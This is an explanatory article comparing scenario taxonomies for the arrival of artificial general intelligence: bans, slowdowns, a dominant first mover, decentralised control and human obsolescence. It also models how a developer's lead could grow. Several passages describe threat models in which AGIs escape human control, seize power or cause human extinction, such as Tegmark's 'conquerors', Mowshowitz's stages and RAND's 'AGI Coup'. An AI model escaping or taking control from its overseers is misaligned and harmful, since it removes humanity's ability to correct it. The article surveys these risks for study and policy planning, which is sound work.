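# Scenarios for the development of artificial general intelligence: bans, slowdowns, a dominant first mover, decentralised control and human obsolescence

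## Which futures are being compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do. Nobody knows what will follow if a company or a state builds it, and many people who study the question describe groups of possible futures rather than predicting one. The futures in each group, or scenario class, share an important feature, such as who controls the technology. Most fall into five classes: governments ban AGI, governments slow its development, the first developer comes to dominate everyone else, control stays spread among many, or humans become obsolete. Disagreements about these futures are partly about facts and partly about what words mean, and the disagreements about words are easier to resolve.

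### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

The definition of AGI has proved hard to apply. In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that for him personally AGI was already here, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. Neither named a test. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), which compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, reports that no test is generally accepted. Scores on a single test can also vary with the software used to run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the player has to infer, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisation behind the benchmark warns that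 even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make the term measurable in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they borrow ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Those models are old now, but it still matters that both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on that ability would have a kind of amnesia, so the total can mislead.

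*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the standard for AGI, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered a financial standard, under which any AI that could earn $100 billion in profit would count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies several families of definition to the same claim and shows that the verdict depends on the definition chosen. Any claim that AGI is here, or is ten years off, should therefore come with a definition.

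Some of the confusion comes from treating two scales as one. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* separates how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator, for example, performs at a superhuman level despite being narrow, and the first large language models were barely articulate despite being general. Superintelligence, at the top of both scales, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in every intellectual field. It might be produced by automated AI research, in which AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI. Hendrycks and colleagues note that strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI, so the order of these milestones is uncertain.

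Transformative AI is instead defined by its effect on society, which must be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, argues that such AI need not be an AGI, since narrow systems could automate a large share of present-day tasks, or help a totalitarian state defeat its rivals and entrench itself. The group also warns against assuming that society will change as soon as someone develops transformative AI. Firms have to adopt the technology first, which can take years, though it may take much less time if the technology consists of agents that act for themselves.

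As of December 2026, the leading AI systems work as agents that write code, run experiments and use computers with limited supervision. AGI Society reports that OpenAI has disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an internal model generated the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people at the company still set the priorities. Performance remains uneven. According to OpenAI figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the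 software that runs the company's models. Their judgment is also weak. When the evaluation organisation METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, so any such description will date quickly.

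### Five classes and a sixth possibility

The classes are easier to tell apart when each has a concrete example. The details of the example worlds below are invented, and many other worlds would fit each class.

- Under a ban, the United States, China and most other states have signed a treaty against training any AI above a set level of capability, and inspectors count the chips in every large data centre. Doctors and programmers go on using the models that existed when the treaty came into force, and nobody may build a better one.
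- Under throttling, developers keep improving their models, but a regulator must approve each step up in scale before training begins. AGI arrives fifteen years later than it would have done, and schools, courts and armies have had those years to prepare.
- With a dominant first mover, one company automates its AI research a few months before its rivals, and its lead widens until nobody can catch up. The company and the government behind it can then shut down any competing project and dictate terms to other states.
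- With decentralised control, hundreds of firms and governments run AGI of similar strength, and many individuals run open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware use them. These owners trade, compete and threaten one another, and none of them can give orders to the rest.
- In a world of human obsolescence, AI systems and robots do almost every job better and more cheaply than people can, and ministers and company directors sign whatever their AI systems recommend. People may live well or badly, but the economy and the state would carry on if they all stayed in bed.

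Some mechanisms for throttling already exist. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes proposals and emerging laws under which a developer must obtain licences and pass evaluations before it can legally scale up further. A regulator that tests for some dangers and ignores others will also affect what developers build, as well as when they build it.

Human obsolescence requires more capable technology than the term AGI implies. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, Replacement AI, for AI that does almost all tasks better and more affordably than people, so that human labour loses its economic use. Those tasks include physical ones, which their definition of AGI leaves out, so a world with AGI could still need people for jobs such as plumbing.

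A sixth possibility is that none of this happens soon. AI might stop short of AGI, or reach it and change society only over many decades, much as earlier technologies did. This idea still has defenders in late 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does far less in real research work than influential forecasts imply. Unlike a ban or a slowdown, this outcome does not require anyone to choose or enforce it. Anyone who divides 100% of their confidence among the five classes has already assumed that AI will get far enough for the classes to apply.

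### Forecasts, scenarios, strategies and end states

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability attached, while a scenario describes what could happen under stated conditions. A strategy sets out what someone should do, and an end state is the situation things settle into. Writers on AI often shift between these, most visibly when they discuss a ban, which can be any of the four.

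If someone puts the chance of an American and Chinese ban on AGI by 2035 at 5%, that is a forecast, and in 2035 we can check whether the ban exists. Roussel and Swoboda (2026) describe a scenario in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where they argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The scenario depends on what governments take their interests to be, and the reasoning could be sound even if no government ever sees its interests the way the scenario assumes.

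In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) proposes a strategy of acting soon to keep open the option of restraining AI, which he considers a relatively small sacrifice today. Governments may one day want to restrain AI and find that they no longer can, because the hardware has spread, the algorithms have improved or someone has released a catastrophically dangerous model. It may also be impossible to tell when the point of no return has come. The proposal is modest, since a government could accept all of it without ever banning anything.

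A ban on artificial general intelligence is an end state only if it holds permanently. A ban that lapses after ten years is a stage on the way to another future, and whoever proposes it still has to say what comes next.

Confusing forecasts with recommendations produces bad arguments in both directions. "No government would ever agree" is a forecast, so it doesn't refute the claim that governments ought to agree. A strategy with a small chance of success can be worth pursuing if enough is at stake, though one with no chance is not. Showing that a ban would be wise also does little to show that one is coming, because governments often pass up wise policies.

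### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The most useful concept for sorting worlds by who controls them is the "singleton", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) explains that this agency would have at least two powers. It could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

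The definition leaves open what kind of agency this is. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans. He also allows for a singleton with no government in the usual sense, in which everyone has adopted a single moral code that rewards those who follow it and ensures that no one gains by holding out. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of people and groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

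Any singleton can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's main example is the arms race, which is costly even when it doesn't end in war and which independent powers may be unable to stop. But a singleton also concentrates risk. When a state ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to happier countries abroad. None of these remedies would exist in a bad singleton.

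Bostrom's short note also combines different kinds of claim. His list of advantages bears on strategy. He forecasts that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and supports this with the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions. He also describes an end state, suggesting that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The historical trend seems the weakest support, since a long run of mergers doesn't show that the last one will happen, and Bostrom himself notes that cryptography could make some centralised singletons harder to form.

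The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several actors hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest. This differs from decentralised control, which can exist even under a singleton. For example, a tolerant world republic might let millions of people own powerful AI systems while keeping final authority for itself.

The usual view is that a first mover might create a singleton through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a lead is decisive depends on the holder's situation, since technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Dominating rivals can also be much harder than destroying them, so a state that could destroy every rival but would be destroyed in return doesn't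 have such an advantage.

People disagree about whether anyone has ever had a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's later treatment of the subject, one reader proposed the United States in the first years of the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that a few more ruined cities would not have crippled it. Even if the first reader was right, the United States did not try to conquer the world. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage would still have to set up a singleton. A singleton could also form without conquest. Bostrom thinks that support for one could grow gradually as coordination problems became more pressing, or quickly after a catastrophe.

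### Why the classes overlap

It would be convenient if the five classes divided up the future like slices of a cake. They don't, because they answer different questions.

| Question | Class | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone build AGI? | Ban | No, for as long as the ban holds |
| How fast does AI advance? | Throttling | More slowly than it otherwise would |
| Who controls AGI? | Dominant first mover | One company, state or coalition |
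| Who controls AGI? | Decentralised control | Many independent actors |
| What remains for humans to do? | Human obsolescence | Nothing that the economy or the state needs |

One history can therefore pass through several classes. For example, regulators might hold AI back for a decade while lagging firms catch up, so that firms in twenty countries reach AGI within the same year. Competition might then push each of them to replace its staff, and later its managers, with AI. This history includes throttling, decentralised control and human obsolescence, so a forecaster could give each of the three a probability of 40% without contradicting herself.

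Some classes can hold at the same time. Bostrom observes that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its security depends. If the first mover did this with AGI, everyone else would live under a ban. Fewer classes conflict. A ban that binds everyone prevents anyone from having AGI while it lasts, and no actor can dominate the world while many others are strong enough to resist it.

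## How do published taxonomies divide the possibilities?

Published taxonomies usually avoid overlaps like those between the five classes by sorting futures on one or two questions, but this leaves some futures out. The alternative is to list as many as possible, as in *60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed list. Its compiler invites additions and accepts any future that seems at least 0.01% likely and doesn't substantially repeat an earlier one. Sixty futures are too many to plan for, and most researchers stop at between three and twelve.

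The taxonomies differ in method as well as content. Some writers work alone from physics or first principles, while others consult dozens of experts over many months. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, developed its *AI National Security Scenarios* from a one-day exercise it ran with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025.

### Limits of the technology

Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, distinguishes four scenarios by how far AI can improve and whether one system can get well ahead of the others.

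- In the singleton scenario, a superintelligence keeps improving itself until it holds a decisive strategic advantage.
- In the multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible, but treaties, politics or competing AI systems stop one from forming.
- In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems reach a limit before any of them can dominate, and they come to depend on one another. People can't switch this network off, for the same reason that they can't switch off the internet or the power grid.
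- In the upper-bound scenario, AI stays below human level and never learns to operate without instructions.

Takahashi's singleton is an AI, whereas Bostrom's broader definition would include a world republic. Takahashi has no separate category for a company or state that dominates the world through an AI it controls.

Which scenario occurs depends on six constraints, two of which concern a system's internal design. First, engineers may be unable, at any realistic cost, to build a machine that copes with as wide a range of situations as a person does. Second, a machine may be unable to design a better version of itself. Self-improvement would be easier if the machine's design consisted of separate modules that it could improve one at a time, but in 2018 nobody had shown that a human-level system would be modular.

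Two more limits concern hardware. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum energy of k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi puts the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times as much, so engineers have plenty of room for improvement, but it is finite. Better hardware also requires experiments, and the physical processes involved don't speed up when an AI thinks faster.

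The remaining two apply when a system has rivals. It has to predict what they will do, and the speed of light limits how quickly a system spread over many places can react as a whole.

If machines never become autonomous, the upper bound holds. If they do, they spread quickly because they save money, and an ecosystem forms. Only a system that escapes all six constraints becomes a singleton. Takahashi finds only one difference between an ecosystem of superintelligences and a multipolar world, which is that somebody in the multipolar world could still seize a decisive strategic advantage.

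His conclusions depend heavily on his premises. He assumes that someone will build any technology that physics permits and that promises a benefit, which rules out a permanent ban. He also assumes that inventions spread and that imbalances of power even out over time, unless chance turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. Anyone who doubts that leads fade will think a singleton is easier to reach than he does.

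### What becomes of people

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, focuses on what life would be like, which the work above reveals little about. It describes twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI over the next 10,000 years. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly summarises each. In the libertarian utopia, for example, property rights keep the peace between humans, cyborgs, superintelligences and uploads, which are human minds running on computers. Under the benevolent dictator, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good.

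A summary of the book by Innovation Vista divides the twelve into three groups.

- Humans and superintelligence coexist in five: the libertarian utopia, the benevolent dictator, the protector god, the zookeeper and the enslaved god, an AI that humans hold captive.
- Something prevents superintelligence in four. An AI blocks it (the gatekeeper), humans block it (1984), people deliberately forget the technology (reversion), or nobody has a reason to build it (the egalitarian utopia).
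- Humanity dies out in three. AIs take its place in two of them, the conquerors and the descendants, and nothing does in the third, self-destruction.

Some scenarios fit their groups poorly. The zookeeper scenario is listed under peaceful coexistence, although few people would want to live as zoo animals. Prevention includes the gatekeeper scenario, in which one superintelligence must already exist to stop the others.

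Tegmark closes the chapter by asking readers what they want, and his scenarios suit that purpose because a reader can imagine living in them. They are less useful for planning. He covers the routes to them in an earlier chapter, so a government can't use the twelve scenarios to work out which one it is heading for. None of them includes throttling either, and a delay of a decade or two is hardly noticeable over 10,000 years.

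In *Stages of Survival*, Zvi Mowshowitz reduces the possibilities to five by asking whether AGI exists, who controls it and whether the result is a catastrophe. In one, which he calls the "Dune solution", the world permanently lacks AGI. In the other four, either humans keep control or the AGIs take it, and each of these can end in catastrophe or not.

The list looks exhaustive, since each question must have some answer in every future, but people may not agree on the answers. If a government orders its AGI to win a war and the AGI does so by an unforeseen method that kills most of humanity, some people would blame the government and others the AGI. People also disagree about whether a world without AGI is itself a catastrophe because of all the benefits lost. Mowshowitz considers such disputes an underappreciated reason why estimates of the probability of doom differ so much.

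Mowshowitz adds a second scheme, which divides the development of AGI into eight stages. In the earliest, nobody can produce AGI without a new training run. Later, someone has a model that could become AGI with extra software, then AGI exists under human control, then some AGIs escape control, and eventually AGIs control the future and perhaps spread into space. Most stages have three levels, according to whether one group, a few groups or many people hold the technology. By default the world moves towards later stages and wider access, and moving back is hard. Mowshowitz wants to know where the world could safely stop, and Tegmark's twelve end states don't help answer that.

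He calls the taxonomy a "fake framework", useful for thinking rather than true. A reader commented that AGI might not be very powerful. Half a data centre might provide the equivalent of one Einstein, and self-improvement might only double that. Such a world could technically count as human control, but the label would hide the most important fact about it, that little had changed.

### What governments do

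Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cover a much shorter period and sort scenarios by how governments respond. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. They think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and that this would probably cause human extinction.

In their first scenario, Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and at some point they use them. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development everywhere. Light-Touch continues the situation of 2025, with private companies in the lead and little government intervention. Under Threat of Sabotage, states keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with one another's projects.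 Barnett and Scher rate how much of each major risk the four scenarios involve:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Lock-in here means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. No scenario rates low on it, including Off Switch and Halt, the scenario that Barnett and Scher favour. They consider the risk in all the others unacceptable.

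The ratings are their own judgements. A halt's low ratings apply only if the halt holds, and the difficulty of achieving one is listed separately as a drawback, so it doesn't affect the ratings. The ratings for loss of control reflect the belief that developers have no reliable way to control a superintelligence and are not on course to find one. Someone who disagreed could change the US National Project's rating for loss of control from High to Low, but would need separate arguments against its ratings for war and lock-in.

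Barnett and Scher built these scenarios partly from other people's writing, and admit that they may have misrepresented some of it. The US National Project, for example, draws on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The scenarios were mainly meant to organise about 400 research questions, which explains why they describe policies more fully than outcomes. The Halt lasts until researchers can justify going on, perhaps decades later, and Barnett and Scher leave open what follows. The list also takes an American point of view, since it includes a US National Project but no Chinese one.

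### Who gains power, and how fast

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, keep the American point of view but sort by the balance of power. Writing for RAND, an American research organisation, they cross two patterns of development with four results, which gives eight scenarios:

| | US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose | Development halts |
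|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues read the literature, drafted scenarios, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. The interviewees saw an earlier and smaller set, so the interviews did not test the final eight. They did influence the choice of axis, because interviewees regularly named centralisation as an important cause of what would follow. Most interviewees were experts in AI, which Pavel and colleagues acknowledge may have tilted the scenarios towards technical matters.

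The RAND team chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, following a style of planning in which an unlikely disaster can deserve preparation because it would be so damaging. The grid therefore can't be used as a forecast. Development halts in two of the eight cells, but this doesn't imply a one-in-four chance of a halt.

No column covers the plausible outcome in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over everybody else. Pavel and colleagues include it in the first two columns because such gains tend to favour one side, but for Brazil or Nigeria it might be the outcome that matters most. The heading "halts" also fits the Corked Bottle only loosely, since both great powers secretly carry on in that scenario. Pavel and colleagues also point out that the two axes influence each other. Cheaper training would spread AGI to more actors and make it harder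 for the United States to stay ahead.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses the speed of AI progress as a variable instead of national advantage. The report, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. According to the Centre's *The future of AI*, they differ in whether automated research makes AI improve fast or progress is gradual, and in whether development is concentrated under one dominant actor or spread across competitors. Each scenario has two endings, making ten in all.

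To develop its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations first listed 25 factors that could alter major decisions about AI. It cut these to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team removed the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with 20 experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry. It assigned no likelihoods and stopped updating the content in April 2025.

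The team excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They wanted a manageable number of scenarios and misuse is more relevant to policy, but they say they did not consider such futures unlikely. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that wide access to powerful AI always ends badly. The team also dropped decisive strategic advantage from the final nine factors, on the grounds that superintelligence would probably produce one anyway. That may be right, but it assumes an answer to the question on which Takahashi's whole scheme depends.

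The British Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), used a similar method for its first set of scenarios in 2023. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Officials reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty and groups its five scenarios by what AI can do in 2030:

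- AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks in Slow Burn and Open Frontier.
- It matches most humans at most cognitive tasks in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy.
- It outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in Take-Off.

The Government Office for Science left British government intervention out of its scenarios so that departments can test their policies against each one. This is sensible, but it means the scenarios show what Britain might face if it did nothing new. None of them centres on a ban, but that doesn't imply that a ban is unlikely.

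### What experts believe

Amadori, Behrens and two colleagues, who work at ControlAI and Conjecture in London, presented *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The paper classifies beliefs about AI's future instead of the possible futures themselves, and identifies three doctrines from experts' public statements.

People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect equally rapid progress, but think humanity will lose control of the AI and then die out or permanently lose its power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most human tasks while states, markets and the basic structure of the economy survive.

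All three doctrines come from two disagreements. The first is about whether AI will become powerful enough to overturn the existing order. The second, only among those who think it will, is about whether anybody can control it.

Individuals don't always fit a single doctrine. Amadori and colleagues name Aschenbrenner, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun as relatively clear examples of dominance, extinction and replacement respectively, but acknowledge that many experts hedge. Amodei appears under all three. They cite him on how a small lead could become insurmountable, list his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, and use one of his essays to illustrate the replacement doctrine. His views needn't be inconsistent, since a person can give some probability to each outcome, but the overlap does mean that the doctrines are more useful for classifying arguments than people.

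A list of beliefs can be useful even if they are all false, because governments act on what they believe. A government convinced of the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to stop a rival's project, while a government that expects only replacement would see those measures as an unprovoked attack. Pavel and colleagues similarly suggest that beliefs about the strategic value of AGI, rather than its actual capabilities, could drive states into conflict.

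### How the taxonomies match the five classes

The table below places each taxonomy's scenarios in the nearest of the five classes. Many of the matches are rough, and some scenarios belong in more than one column.

| Taxonomy | Ban | Throttling | Dominant first mover | Decentralised control | Human obsolescence | None of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi | No match | No match | Singleton, if an AI counts as the first mover | Multipolar; ecosystem | No match | Upper bound |
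| Tegmark | 1984; reversion; gatekeeper | No match | Enslaved god | Libertarian utopia | Benevolent dictator; protector god; zookeeper; descendants; conquerors | Egalitarian utopia; self-destruction |
| Mowshowitz | Dune solution | No match | Human control, with one group holding AGI | Human control, with many holding AGI | AGIs in control, catastrophic or not | Human-induced catastrophe |
| Barnett and Scher | Off Switch and Halt | Threat of Sabotage | US National Project | Light-Touch, while it lasts | No match | |
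| Pavel and colleagues | The Corked Bottle, on paper | The Corked Bottle, in practice | The New '90s; Authoritarian Advantage | Multilateral Coalition; Cold War 2; The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |
| Centre for Future Generations | Diplomacy, if it leads to a pause | Diplomacy, if it leads to licensing | Big AI, in part | Plateau, in part, with AI below AGI | Take-off, if humans lose control | Plateau; Arms Race |
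| Government Office for Science | No match | No match | No match | Open Frontier, in part | Transformation Economy and Take-Off, in part | Slow Burn; Augmented Growth |
| Amadori and colleagues | No match | No match | Dominance | No match | Replacement, in its extreme form; extinction, if humans hand over control | Extinction, if AI seizes control |

Taxonomies omit throttling more often than any other class of scenario. A slowdown changes when things happen, so schemes that sort scenarios by their final outcome have no category for it. The few taxonomies that include it deal with policy over the next decade or so.

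The last column shows a weakness in the five classes, which is that none is reserved for human extinction. If a misaligned AI seized power and killed everyone, human labour and decisions would no longer be needed, but "obsolescence" would be a poor description of what happened. Tegmark lists extinction separately, as do Amadori and colleagues. In the five classes, extinction is a possible outcome within several, which makes sense for comparing who controls AI but can mislead readers whose main question is whether people survive.

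In this doctrine, "replacement" can mean anything from modest automation to an economy that needs almost no human workers. Only the latter extreme resembles human obsolescence, and even then the doctrine's supporters expect people to remain as consumers and owners of capital.

Most of these writers consider whether the first developer might dominate, but they give that possibility different roles. Takahashi treats it as a point where scenarios diverge. Barnett and Scher treat it as something a US National Project would have to achieve by turning its lead in AI into a decisive advantage, which it might fail to do. The Centre for Future Generations treats it as a probable by-product of superintelligence, and Amadori and colleagues treat it as a belief that some people hold. Comparing their lists can't settle which role is right.

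### One history in three taxonomies

An invented history shows how much depends on the choice of taxonomy. In 2029 the American government takes over the country's leading AI company, which is eighteen months ahead of every rival. Before the project can exploit its lead, one of its systems causes a serious accident, and in 2031 all the major powers agree to stop training above a set scale. The agreement lasts seven years, during which researchers elsewhere catch up. After it lapses, firms in a dozen countries build AGI within months of one another. By 2050 AI systems do nearly all paid work. Ministers still sign every law, but none has rejected an AI's advice for years. People live comfortably, and most are content.

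In Takahashi's scheme, whether this is a multipolar world or an ecosystem depends on what would have happened without the agreement. It is multipolar if the American project could have gained a decisive strategic advantage and only the agreement prevented it, and an ecosystem if AI would have reached its limits first. Even a historian with perfect records might be unable to tell which.

Under Barnett and Scher's categories, the world is in a US National Project in 2029, a Halt from 2031 to 2038, and then something close to Light-Touch. They allow for such transitions and include a diagram of how one scenario might lead to another. But their categories can't distinguish 2040, when people still have jobs, from 2050, when hardly anyone does, because government policy is the same in both years.

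Mowshowitz's five outcomes concern that later period, and three of them fit it. Humans may be in control, since ministers could still refuse to sign. Aligned AGIs may be in control and all may be well, since ministers never do refuse. Someone who thinks losing control of the future is a catastrophe in itself, however comfortable people are, would call it an AGI-induced catastrophe. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every event from 2029 to 2050 and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had occurred.

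## Could the first developer pull ahead for good?

The American project in the invented history lost its eighteen-month lead only because it stopped training for seven years. If it had carried on, the lead might have become permanent. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect leads to do that, and Amadori and colleagues set out their reasoning, which has four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do most or all of the work of AI research.
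2. Progress no longer depends on how much human experts can do. Where chips or energy are short, AI helps there too, for instance by designing more efficient chips.
3. The pace now depends on how good a developer's best AI is at research, so the developer with the best AI also improves fastest.
4. The leader's gap grows at an ever faster rate, and even a small head start becomes impossible to make up.

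The last step doesn't follow from the other three without another assumption. The leader improves faster, but in a few months the follower will reach the leader's present level and can then improve as fast as the leader does now. Whether the gap grows depends on how much each improvement adds to the next.

### A model of two developers

A simple equation makes this precise. Let A be a developer's capability and t be time:

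dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall speed, and p sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When A doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^p. If two developers have the same k and p, and the second starts six months after the first, the second always stays exactly six months behind. The value of p affects how large a gap in capability that delay produces.

If p = 1, capability grows exponentially. Suppose it doubles every 3.6 months. A leader six months ahead is then 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2 times as capable as the follower, and that ratio stays constant. The absolute difference keeps growing, but the follower can always do what the leader could do six months earlier, so it isn't obviously beaten.

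For other values of p, a developer that starts from A = 1 follows the curve A = [1 − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p − 1)). The table gives the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. Every column has the same initial growth rate, equivalent to a doubling every 3.6 months.

| Months since the leader started | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
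| 18 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 17 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 3.2 | about 1,100 |

If p is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1 and the head start gradually stops mattering. If p is above 1, the ratio grows without limit, and at p = 1.2 the leader's capability becomes infinite just before month 26. No real AI can be infinitely capable, so something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips or energy, would have to slow the growth before then.

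These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the outcome depends on p, which can change over time. If p is above 1 for a year and then drops below 1, the leader surges ahead, and then the follower slowly catches up.

### Does AI speed up its own improvement?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of the pace. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons in its original data had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. Growth has therefore risen from roughly threefold a year to tenfold. If nothing else had changed, a p of exactly 1 would have kept the doubling time constant, and a p above 1 would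 have shortened it, as observed.

But a lot else has changed. Developers have spent far more on chips and staff, which raises k but does not change p. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, offers another explanation, which is that developers rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, though the prediction extends to the end of 2027.

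Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's leading models are well past the easier range, so it can't explain their rapid recent progress. If anything, it inflated earlier growth, which makes the acceleration since then look smaller than it was.

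Time horizons come from tests, whereas OpenAI's figures come from its own research. Its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These rates show that AI supplies more labour, but not that research as a whole has sped up equally. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

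Naam bases his objection to AI forecasts on the same data, looking at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from METR's trend gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about twelve minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about nine. The comparison may be too harsh, since researchers sometimes give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible. It also leaves out Anthropic, which has published less detailed data and may be further ahead. But it does show that AI may perform much worse on ordinary work, which a feedback loop depends on, than its test scores suggest.

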